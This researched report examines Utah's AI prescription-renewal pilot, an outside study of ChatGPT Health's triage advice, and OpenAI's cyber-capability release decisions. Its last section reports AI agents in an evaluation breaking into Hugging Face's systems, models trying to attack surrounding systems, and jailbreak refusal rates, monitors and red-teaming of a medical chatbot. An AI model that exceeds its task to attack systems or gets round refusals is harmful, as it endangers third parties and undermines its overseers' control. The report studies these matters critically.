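| AI recommended renewal; first physician wanted more information, second did not | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal; both physicians wanted more information | 2 |
| AI escalated; physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated; physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

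*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, said that this "looks very reasonable". In a slide deck, *Healthcare AI*, state officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Both assessments are fair within limits, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small.

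The 97% is also a generous count, and the 91% is more informative. A second doctor looked at a renewal only if the first had doubts, and one approval was enough, so the second review could only raise the score. If two doctors each independently objected to a random 9% of renewals, at least one would approve 99% of the time (1 − 0.09 × 0.09), while both would approve only 83% of the time (0.91 × 0.91).

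Excess caution is the safer error because the patient gets a telehealth appointment instead of an instant renewal. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the extra approvals will come from the cases the AI was least sure about, and the results from the first five months won't show how well it handles those cases.

A deeper weakness of agreement as a measure of safety is that the doctor and the AI can lack the same information. For example, a woman's kidneys may have worsened since her last prescription. The blood test that would reveal this is in a hospital's records, but nobody has explained the result to her. When the chatbot asks whether anything has changed, she says no, and the AI recommends a renewal. Doctronic's doctor reads the same answers and agrees. The case counts as a success, although the dose may now be wrong for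 her. Epic's internal test of its sepsis model had a similar problem, missing a fault because the test and the model used the same definition.

The board's chair, Alan Smith, said at a meeting in May that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it has, and that patients leave things out, sometimes by accident (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, warned the board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

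Patient outcomes would be better evidence. Researchers could compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, and count hospital visits, missed doses and drug reactions in both groups. This comparison could also show benefits that an agreement rate can't, such as fewer people running out of their tablets. The state plans to measure patient outcomes, but the office wrote in a status report about three months after launch, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits" because most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases.

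### What a clean record can rule out

According to the same report, neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. When the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate".

A simple rule gives the most that a clean record can prove. If serious harm happens in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

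(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm. The founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year, so the last column applies each bound to 20,000 people.

| Cases without serious harm | Upper bound on the rate | Harmed out of 20,000 at that rate |
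|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of phase one) | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 (end of phase two) | 0.24% | 48 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Renewing a statin for someone who has taken it for ten years is rarely dangerous. But a phase one with no serious harm would not show whether the system is very safe or seriously harms one patient in a hundred.

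Even these ceilings assume that someone would notice every harm. Doctronic does not alert patients' own doctors to renewals, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, so a doctor treating a bleed might not know that an AI had renewed the blood thinner. The harmless cases in phase one also reflect the AI and a doctor working together. If the doctor stops a bad renewal, the case counts as harmless, though the AI alone would have let it through. Phase two is the first test of the software acting by itself, which is a good reason to review every case in it.

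The risks also vary by drug. Among 250 patients and about 190 drugs, only a handful may take a blood thinner, and safe renewals of contraceptives are not evidence that apixaban renewals are safe. The state's change to counting by medication group is therefore an improvement. If the groups follow the drug classes in the agreement, which puts blood thinners and antiplatelet drugs in one class, doctors will check 250 of those prescriptions in advance. However, the new rule counts prescriptions, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back for a second or third, so the 250 may come from considerably fewer people.

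Doctors' checks in phase three would be slow to find rare faults. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, 0.24% of them wrongly, and doctors check 10%. In 79% of months, their sample would include none of the wrong renewals (0.9976¹⁰⁰). In that phase, the state would depend mainly on complaints and on reports from pharmacists.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked for the pilot to be "immediately suspended pending further discussion". They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill calls for a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

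The state refused the next day. The two directors replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in phase one, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added in a footnote that the board should have agreed its letter in a public meeting. The board held one on May 21, and the members present ratified the letter unanimously, although two explained why they had not signed it. The members also voted to meet the AI office to discuss how to regulate such pilots.

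The board had good reason to object to the process. The agreement called for Doctronic to share its benchmark results with the board, but the board says nobody told it about the trial until patients were already using the system. The state's reply is a good defence of phase one, the only phase under way, but phase two removes the doctor's review before dispensing on which that defence depends.

On medical questions, the board compared the AI with careful practice, but ordinary practice is often less careful. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6, the AI office pointed out that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or whatever amount the pharmacy last dispensed, without the prescriber's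 approval. A week later, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) rightly objected that renewals often need individual judgement, but many patients don't get it now.

### Health records

The memorandum describes the AI's limits more frankly than the reply to the board did. Surescripts holds a record of the drugs a patient has received, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office conceded that this information matters most in long-term illness, the area Doctronic works in. It also conceded that the comparison with emergency rooms and pharmacists was "not a complete defense".

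The office considered three options. It could require Doctronic to retrieve a patient's health record or give her a free telehealth appointment before renewing a prescription. It could have Doctronic recommend both and record the patient's reason for declining. Or it could change nothing. The office chose the second option, arguing that the first would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

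That argument is weaker than it looks, because under the strict option a patient with no record could still use the service after one free video call. Only patients who refused the call would be excluded. The office also argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record matters most. But later in the same document, it proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, should have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. If those drugs need test results to be renewed safely, the list still included medicines for which a patient's record matters.

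The office proposed other sensible protections for riskier drugs, including questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. It also recommended taking flecainide off the list. By late November the state had removed it, along with butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills.

### Liability and outside testing

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, March 2026). She thought it deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She objected that there was little information about the system's performance, that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment,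 and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. She also worried that patients who renew prescriptions without a visit would miss preventive care.

The office's memorandum supported what she said about liability. Doctronic stated in its terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and removing the cap for renewals. The office now states in its FAQ that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves.

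The FAQ is less accurate about the doctors whose names appear on the prescriptions. It describes their licensing standards as "untouched", but in its agreement with Doctronic, the Division promised not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician who relies on the AI and merely serves as the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but Mello observes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out who is liable for this kind of AI error, mostly because no one has asked them to decide.

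Security researchers had meanwhile red-teamed Doctronic's chatbot, meaning they deliberately tried to make it misbehave. In March they announced that they had got it to repeat false claims about vaccines and give dangerous advice on doses and treatment. They reported that the faults persisted after they had warned the company. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes, however, that the researchers used the public chatbot and that the Utah service has some separate safeguards.

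The AI office concluded that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduced the likelihood of harm "to typical users" and that hard stops prevented the dispensing of controlled drugs. That is plausible, especially while a doctor signs every renewal. But the researchers' findings show that Doctronic's own testing had missed serious faults in a related product. They don't establish that the renewal service would make the same mistakes, but they are a reason to have outsiders attack it before phase two.

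### The FDA stands back

A state can waive only its own rules, and Doctronic's agreement leaves federal law in force, including the FDA's authority over medical software. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. A spokesperson said in July that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots.

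The agency's restraint gives Doctronic room to operate, but it is not evidence that the product is safe. It also leaves Utah as the only regulator examining the software, at least for now, and the same state office sponsors the experiment and judges its results. The directors told the board that Utah has no financial interest in any company's success. Even so, an office with a mandate to "foster innovation" may find it awkward to conclude that its first medical pilot failed.

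### The pilot and its successors by December 2026

The state has since begun the independent evaluation that Mello found missing. Officials told the medical board that a third party would validate Doctronic's reported data. As of November 25, the office's FAQ included no findings from that evaluation, so the published agreement rates are still based on the work of Doctronic's own doctors.

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. The late November FAQ still listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and described any continuation as "a decision this office has to make". It did not mention an extension or the phase Doctronic had reached. The slow progress is mildly reassuring because the state did not hurry Doctronic into phase two, even though the company had hoped for far more patients.

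The sandbox has grown quickly, and Legion Health and August AI also have agreements to renew prescriptions. Legion renews some psychiatric drugs, and its software must hand over to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician agreement rate above 98% for Legion's first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. Doctronic never had to meet such thresholds. Its 91% would fall well short and its 97% would also miss them, although Legion's short list of drugs may make agreement easier.

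Two other companies go beyond renewals. Nolla Health's AI can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels for it, and Expect Fitness offers assessments and physical therapy exercises. At first, two Utah-licensed physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions. The company can apply for lighter review only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops (rules that force the AI to block or escalate a case). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems in the state, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment.

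The office also vets proposals more thoroughly than it did in 2025. Clinicians on an advisory network and a working group of the medical board review them, and new applicants will have to be assessed by outside evaluators approved by the office. Mello is now listed as a member of the advisory network. The state has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI soon leads to many more, when Utah had just approved its second company for prescription renewals, before the state let an AI diagnose anyone.

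## ChatGPT Health and the outside study that followed its launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after Utah announced the Doctronic trial. Doctronic needed a state office's agreement before its software could renew a prescription, whereas OpenAI made the decision to launch by itself. ChatGPT Health is a section of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) suggests using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments and compare insurance options. At first OpenAI admitted only a small group of users from a waiting list, although ordinary ChatGPT was already answering health questions from more than 230 million people a week.

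OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 260 physicians over two years, and that they had commented on its models' answers more than 600,000 times. It had also evaluated the underlying model on HealthBench, its own benchmark, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians. The announcement gave no scores and mentioned no independent check.

OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This label helps keep the product out of the category that the FDA reviews before sale, because the stated purpose affects whether a product counts as a medical device, as it does with AI scribes in England. But OpenAI also reported that physicians had shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and advice on how urgently to see a doctor is triage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured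 test of triage recommendations* that such products act as triage tools despite their disclaimers, and may need the kind of pre-sale evaluation that medical devices get.

### Sixty written cases

The researchers, most of them at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested ChatGPT Health between January 9 and 11, days after its launch. *Nature Medicine* published their results on February 23. The researchers described the study as the first independent evaluation of the product, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

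The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They varied each of the 60 cases in 16 ways by combining four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. They entered each of the resulting 960 prompts in a new conversation.

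ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians, all authors of the paper, had independently set the correct level from clinical guidelines and their own experience. They agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). For half the cases they accepted only one level, and those cases gave the following results:

| Correct advice | Cases | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
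|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

In the other half, where the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels, 96% of answers fell within the acceptable range.

Some accounts give the wrong error rate for the non-urgent cases. ChatGPT Health got 35% of non-urgent answers and 48% of emergency answers right, but epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports both figures as error rates, calling the system "most error‑prone" in these two groups. This mistake is easy to make because the study's abstract puts the figures next to the word "failures". ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 65% of non-urgent answers, mostly by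 recommending a scheduled appointment, and never sent these patients to an emergency department.

Even the correct figure overstates how badly the product performed. ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 95% of its answers to non-urgent cases when it had only symptoms, and in 34% when it also had test results. It told a patient with a sore throat and a negative strep test to stay at home all 16 times. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, sometimes explicitly to check for strep. The physicians had set the same correct answer for both versions, but suggesting a strep test to someone who has not had one is not a serious mistake.

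### The emergencies

The 52% comes from 33 wrong answers about two patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables break the emergencies down by condition:

| Emergency | Missed with test results | Missed with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

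The 36-year-old asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler had brought only partial relief. His blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which the researchers treated as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described this in one answer as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but it usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

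Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health correctly named the condition in a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes, but in five answers it did not send him to the emergency department. Those answers called the case early or mild, or described his other results as reassuring. It made these mistakes only when it was given his laboratory results, some of which were normal.

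The researchers added the four textbook emergencies during peer review, and ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 answers. Counting all six emergencies, it missed 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often it would miss a real emergency, because that rate depends on which emergencies people ask about.

Of the four factors, only a comment from friends or family had a statistically significant effect. The advice changed in 13% of borderline cases with such a comment, compared with 3% without one. The abstract emphasizes shifts towards less urgent care, but these were only 21 of the 40. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the data are consistent with ChatGPT Health under-triaging Black patients up to 14 percentage points more often than white patients.

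The researchers also tested a banner that links users to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one test, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained only his symptoms, and in none when the prompt also included normal blood test results. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers.

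Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as calling the alert banners "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence that they were inverted is weaker than the evidence that they were erratic. The banner appeared in 17% of answers to patients who had identified a method of suicide and in 24% of answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, but all the banners in the second group came from a single scenario.

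### Why 960 answers are not 960 tests

The 16 variations of each case were meant to test whether a patient's race changes ChatGPT Health's advice, and they are useful for that. But because they repeat the same medical problem, they provide little evidence about how ChatGPT Health would handle a different illness.

Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth with this formula:

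effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of answers per case, and *ρ* measures how alike the answers to one case are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different cases) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* were 1, the 960 answers would give only as much information as 60 independent answers.

The miss rates for the four emergency cases behind the 52% ranged from 0% to 94%, which gives a *ρ* of about 0.62. The 64 answers therefore carry as much information as 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six, independent answers. This widens the 95% margin of error from 39%–64% to roughly 12%–91%, and the calculation still counts two versions of the same patient as separate cases.

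Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for clustering when they tested the effects of race and the other factors, but their abstract gives the 52% without a margin of error. In the study's peer review file, one reviewer objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations barely affect its answers. The same caution applies to the textbook emergencies, which consisted of eight written cases. Eight independent successes would rule out only miss rates above about 31%.

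Written cases also leave out most of what happens when a frightened person uses a chatbot. Another reviewer pointed out that real users write long, disorganised messages, and that people in an emergency are more likely to call 911. The researchers replied that HealthBench tests emergency referrals, which suggests that OpenAI expected such questions. The researchers also expected ChatGPT Health to do worse with real users because they leave out symptoms. That is plausible, although real users can also supply missing details if the chatbot asks a follow-up question.

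The study also could not show what patients would have done without the chatbot. About 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, according to Medical Economics, and some of those users might otherwise have waited until morning without asking anyone. Nadkarni himself told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real".

### Did the answer format cause the errors?

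The researchers instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter, even if it would normally ask questions. A reviewer had suggested allowing free answers, but the researchers kept the format and listed it as a limitation. After publication, OpenAI raised a similar objection. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company welcomed the research, but that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which users add details and answer questions. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of people had access while OpenAI worked on safety.

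Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how the answer format affects triage results. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first experiment, which used their own asthma case, three of the models chose the letter for emergency care in at most 24% of runs but recommended emergency care every time with free-text answers. The other two recommended it every time in both formats.

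An early version of their paper blamed the format rather than the models. Then they ran the Mount Sinai team's own cases through six models, and the pattern reversed. These are the results for the four emergency cases behind the 52%:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
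| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore dropped their general claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance. They attribute the 50% to the four-level scale, which has no level for "today". The models typically told the ketoacidosis patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home ketone test was high or he could not do one. The AI models that scored the answers often classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours", which counted as a miss. A physician who reviewed two of the free-text answers to these emergencies judged both safe.

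Their results show that the 52% is a poor measure of how dangerous the advice was, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the original prompt for the asthma patient with symptoms only, it recommended emergency care in all 16 variations. ChatGPT Health, which ran on a smaller model called gpt-5-mini, did so in one. The format was the same, so it can't explain the difference.

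Doctors also disagree about the asthma case, which accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send that patient to the emergency department. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought other advice was also defensible. That physician's view does not outweigh the judgment of three doctors who worked from guidelines, but the headline figure depends too heavily on this one case.

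An experiment using a scripted conversation would settle OpenAI's objection. The chatbot could ask questions, and every model would get the same prepared replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important experiment missing from this research, including their own work.

### Later versions

OpenAI has changed the model and the product since January. It released GPT-5.5 Instant to free users in May, and on July 23 it began offering Health to all logged-in adults in the United States. Users can now let ChatGPT use their connected records in any conversation. Early testers held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated section, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

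The Mount Sinai study appeared five months before the wide release, whereas hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model for about three years before an outside team reported its faults. The staged launch deserves some credit for this earlier warning. OpenAI's July announcement does not mention the study, so it is unclear what the company did with the warning.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians compared answers from the company's models with answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The reviewing physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher and found that it missed fewer warning signs and referrals. OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers in which its monitors flagged a factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This is better evidence than the January announcement offered, and it addresses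 the weakness that the Mount Sinai team found. But OpenAI chose the test and the monitors, and the 71% fall is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

Outside researchers have tested related models, with better results than in January. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of patients' questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Breathing problems were ChatGPT Health's worst area in January, so ChatGPT-5.5's result is reassuring, although four misses in 50 are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 19%.

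Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of their errors were on the side of too much urgency. The researchers allowed for repeated use of the same cases, which widened the margin of error to between 1.8% and 15.9%. (Two of them work at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings.)

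Neither study tested the product that OpenAI launched in July, with a patient's own records connected. No independent safety test of that version appears to have been published by early December. The Mount Sinai team told Medical Economics that it plans to test updated versions.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

The 52% figure comes from gpt-5-mini's answers to one style of prompt over three days in January, so an American who opens Health today can infer very little from it about the answer she will get. Newer versions are also not always safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from four families. The newer model caught more emergencies in two families, fewer in one and the same share in the fourth (GPT-5 and GPT-5.4).

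Repeated testing would need far more emergency cases than the Mount Sinai team used. If one version missed 8% of emergencies and the next missed 4%, researchers would need about 550 different emergency cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or somewhat fewer if they gave both versions the same cases. Some cases would also have to stay secret. Ramaswamy and colleagues published all of theirs, which let Fraile Navarro and colleagues check the work but also means later models may have trained on them.

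Testers would also need the developer's help. The Mount Sinai team could not choose the model behind ChatGPT Health or keep it from changing, and an outsider who gets a different result next month can't easily tell whether the model has changed or its answers vary. Old versions also disappear. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran their main tests in March, but when they tried to repeat some failed runs in August, the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4. A developer could solve much of this problem by labelling each version, announcing changes and keeping old versions available to researchers.

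Monitoring real conversations can catch faults that written cases miss. A patient foundation runs a chatbot about Parkinson's disease, and *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* reviews its conversations from the first day of public use. One explicitly suicidal message had not triggered the emergency protocol. The paper warns, however, that monitoring cannot replace validation before launch, because by the time a reviewer finds such a message, someone has already sent it and received the wrong response.

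Rerunning the tests takes little work. For the Mount Sinai study, five people collected ChatGPT Health's answers in three days through the ordinary website. Most of the effort would go into writing hundreds of new emergency cases and getting doctors to agree on the right advice for each, but researchers could reuse much of that work whenever the model changed.

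## OpenAI's release decisions on models able to carry out cyberattacks

OpenAI decided on its own to launch ChatGPT Health and announced no pass mark for it. For models that could break into computer networks, it has a written framework, which it wrote itself. In 2026 it restricted access to several of these models, delayed one and shelved another.

| Model | OpenAI's decision | Who got the fullest cyber abilities | Outside testing before release |
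|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Release to defenders only | Security professionals in the Daybreak programme | Unclear for this version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited preview in June, wider release in July | Preview customers at first | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delay in August, release on September 3 | A small group of testers, then approved defenders | Yes, including whether it obeys restrictions |
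| GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | Nobody outside OpenAI | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Release on November 17 | Approved defenders in Daybreak | Yes, including an attack on a simulated network |

### How a model gets its cyber rating

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's rulebook for the gravest risks from its models. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal duties, the company describes the rulebook as its own approach, which sometimes goes further than the law requires. The two cyber ratings that matter here are High and, above it, Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

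- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal

Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, so OpenAI's staff judge whether a model qualifies by weighing benchmark scores and experts' tests together. GPT-6 Astra, the first model they rated Critical, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the experts' tests that followed, it broke through the defences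 of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

Irregular, an outside security testing company, was less sure about hardened targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved every task in two of three groups of individual challenges and could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two sets of testers may have used different targets, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's rating was more cautious than Irregular's assessment, and it came with weeks of delay, although a frightening rating can also be good publicity.

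A Critical rating does not bar a release. OpenAI must first conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", both while it develops the model and after launch. The safeguards have to deal with people who misuse the model and with a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorised. Against misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, scans conversations with automated classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. Against unauthorised actions, it trains the model to stay within its assigned task and runs monitors that can stop it midway. Inside the company, the precautions for Astra included isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. (Alignment here means that a model respects the limits its developer and users set.)

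OpenAI therefore defines the danger, measures it, chooses the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. It can also change the rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August while applying it to Astra. Rules written for weaker models may well need replacing, but a framework that changes while in use works poorly as a fixed standard for outsiders.

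### GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol

Security teams need to find the same flaws as attackers, so a model that refuses all such work cannot help the people who defend hospitals and banks do it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme therefore gives vetted security professionals access to models that refuse fewer requests. Through Daybreak, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company added a more capable successor in November, which it had trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

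The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the general model, GPT-5.5. It solved 71.4% of expert-level security puzzles, according to gentic.news, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos. It is unclear whether AISI ran these tests before the release. The results help in judging what GPT-5.5 could do, but they don't measure how well OpenAI vets the people who get the Cyber version, whose safety depends heavily on that vetting.

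In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval of access, because of security concerns (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI responded by starting with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, then released the model more widely in July. OpenAI wrote in August that it had assessed Sol at High rather than Critical. Because the government had made a request, the final decision still lay with the company, at least formally.

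Restricting customers' access did not reduce the risk inside OpenAI. That summer, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved. OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, Sol was more dangerous in OpenAI's test environment than in customers' hands, and no release decision could have changed that.

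### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had Critical cyber abilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework's threshold thus affected OpenAI's behaviour before the company was sure Astra had crossed it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

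The rating was only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident, and it held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the biggest of them on August 28.

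Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had meanwhile insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it need not slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but the public had to rely on both companies' own accounts. OpenAI has since promised to push for international standards on when development should slow or stop, although the standards it is building with other developers are voluntary.

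OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. In *Path to Astra*, it names no person or committee that made the decision. Its main evidence was a comparison with Sol:

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests designed to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems when given a very hard security task | 56% | 0% |

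The second test recreated the conditions behind the Hugging Face break-in, with production safeguards off, and Astra's result is a large improvement. The first test's result is harder to interpret. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of succeeding within eight attempts (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Refusals alone would not stop an attacker who kept trying, but the real odds of success should be lower because classifiers and account monitoring add further barriers.

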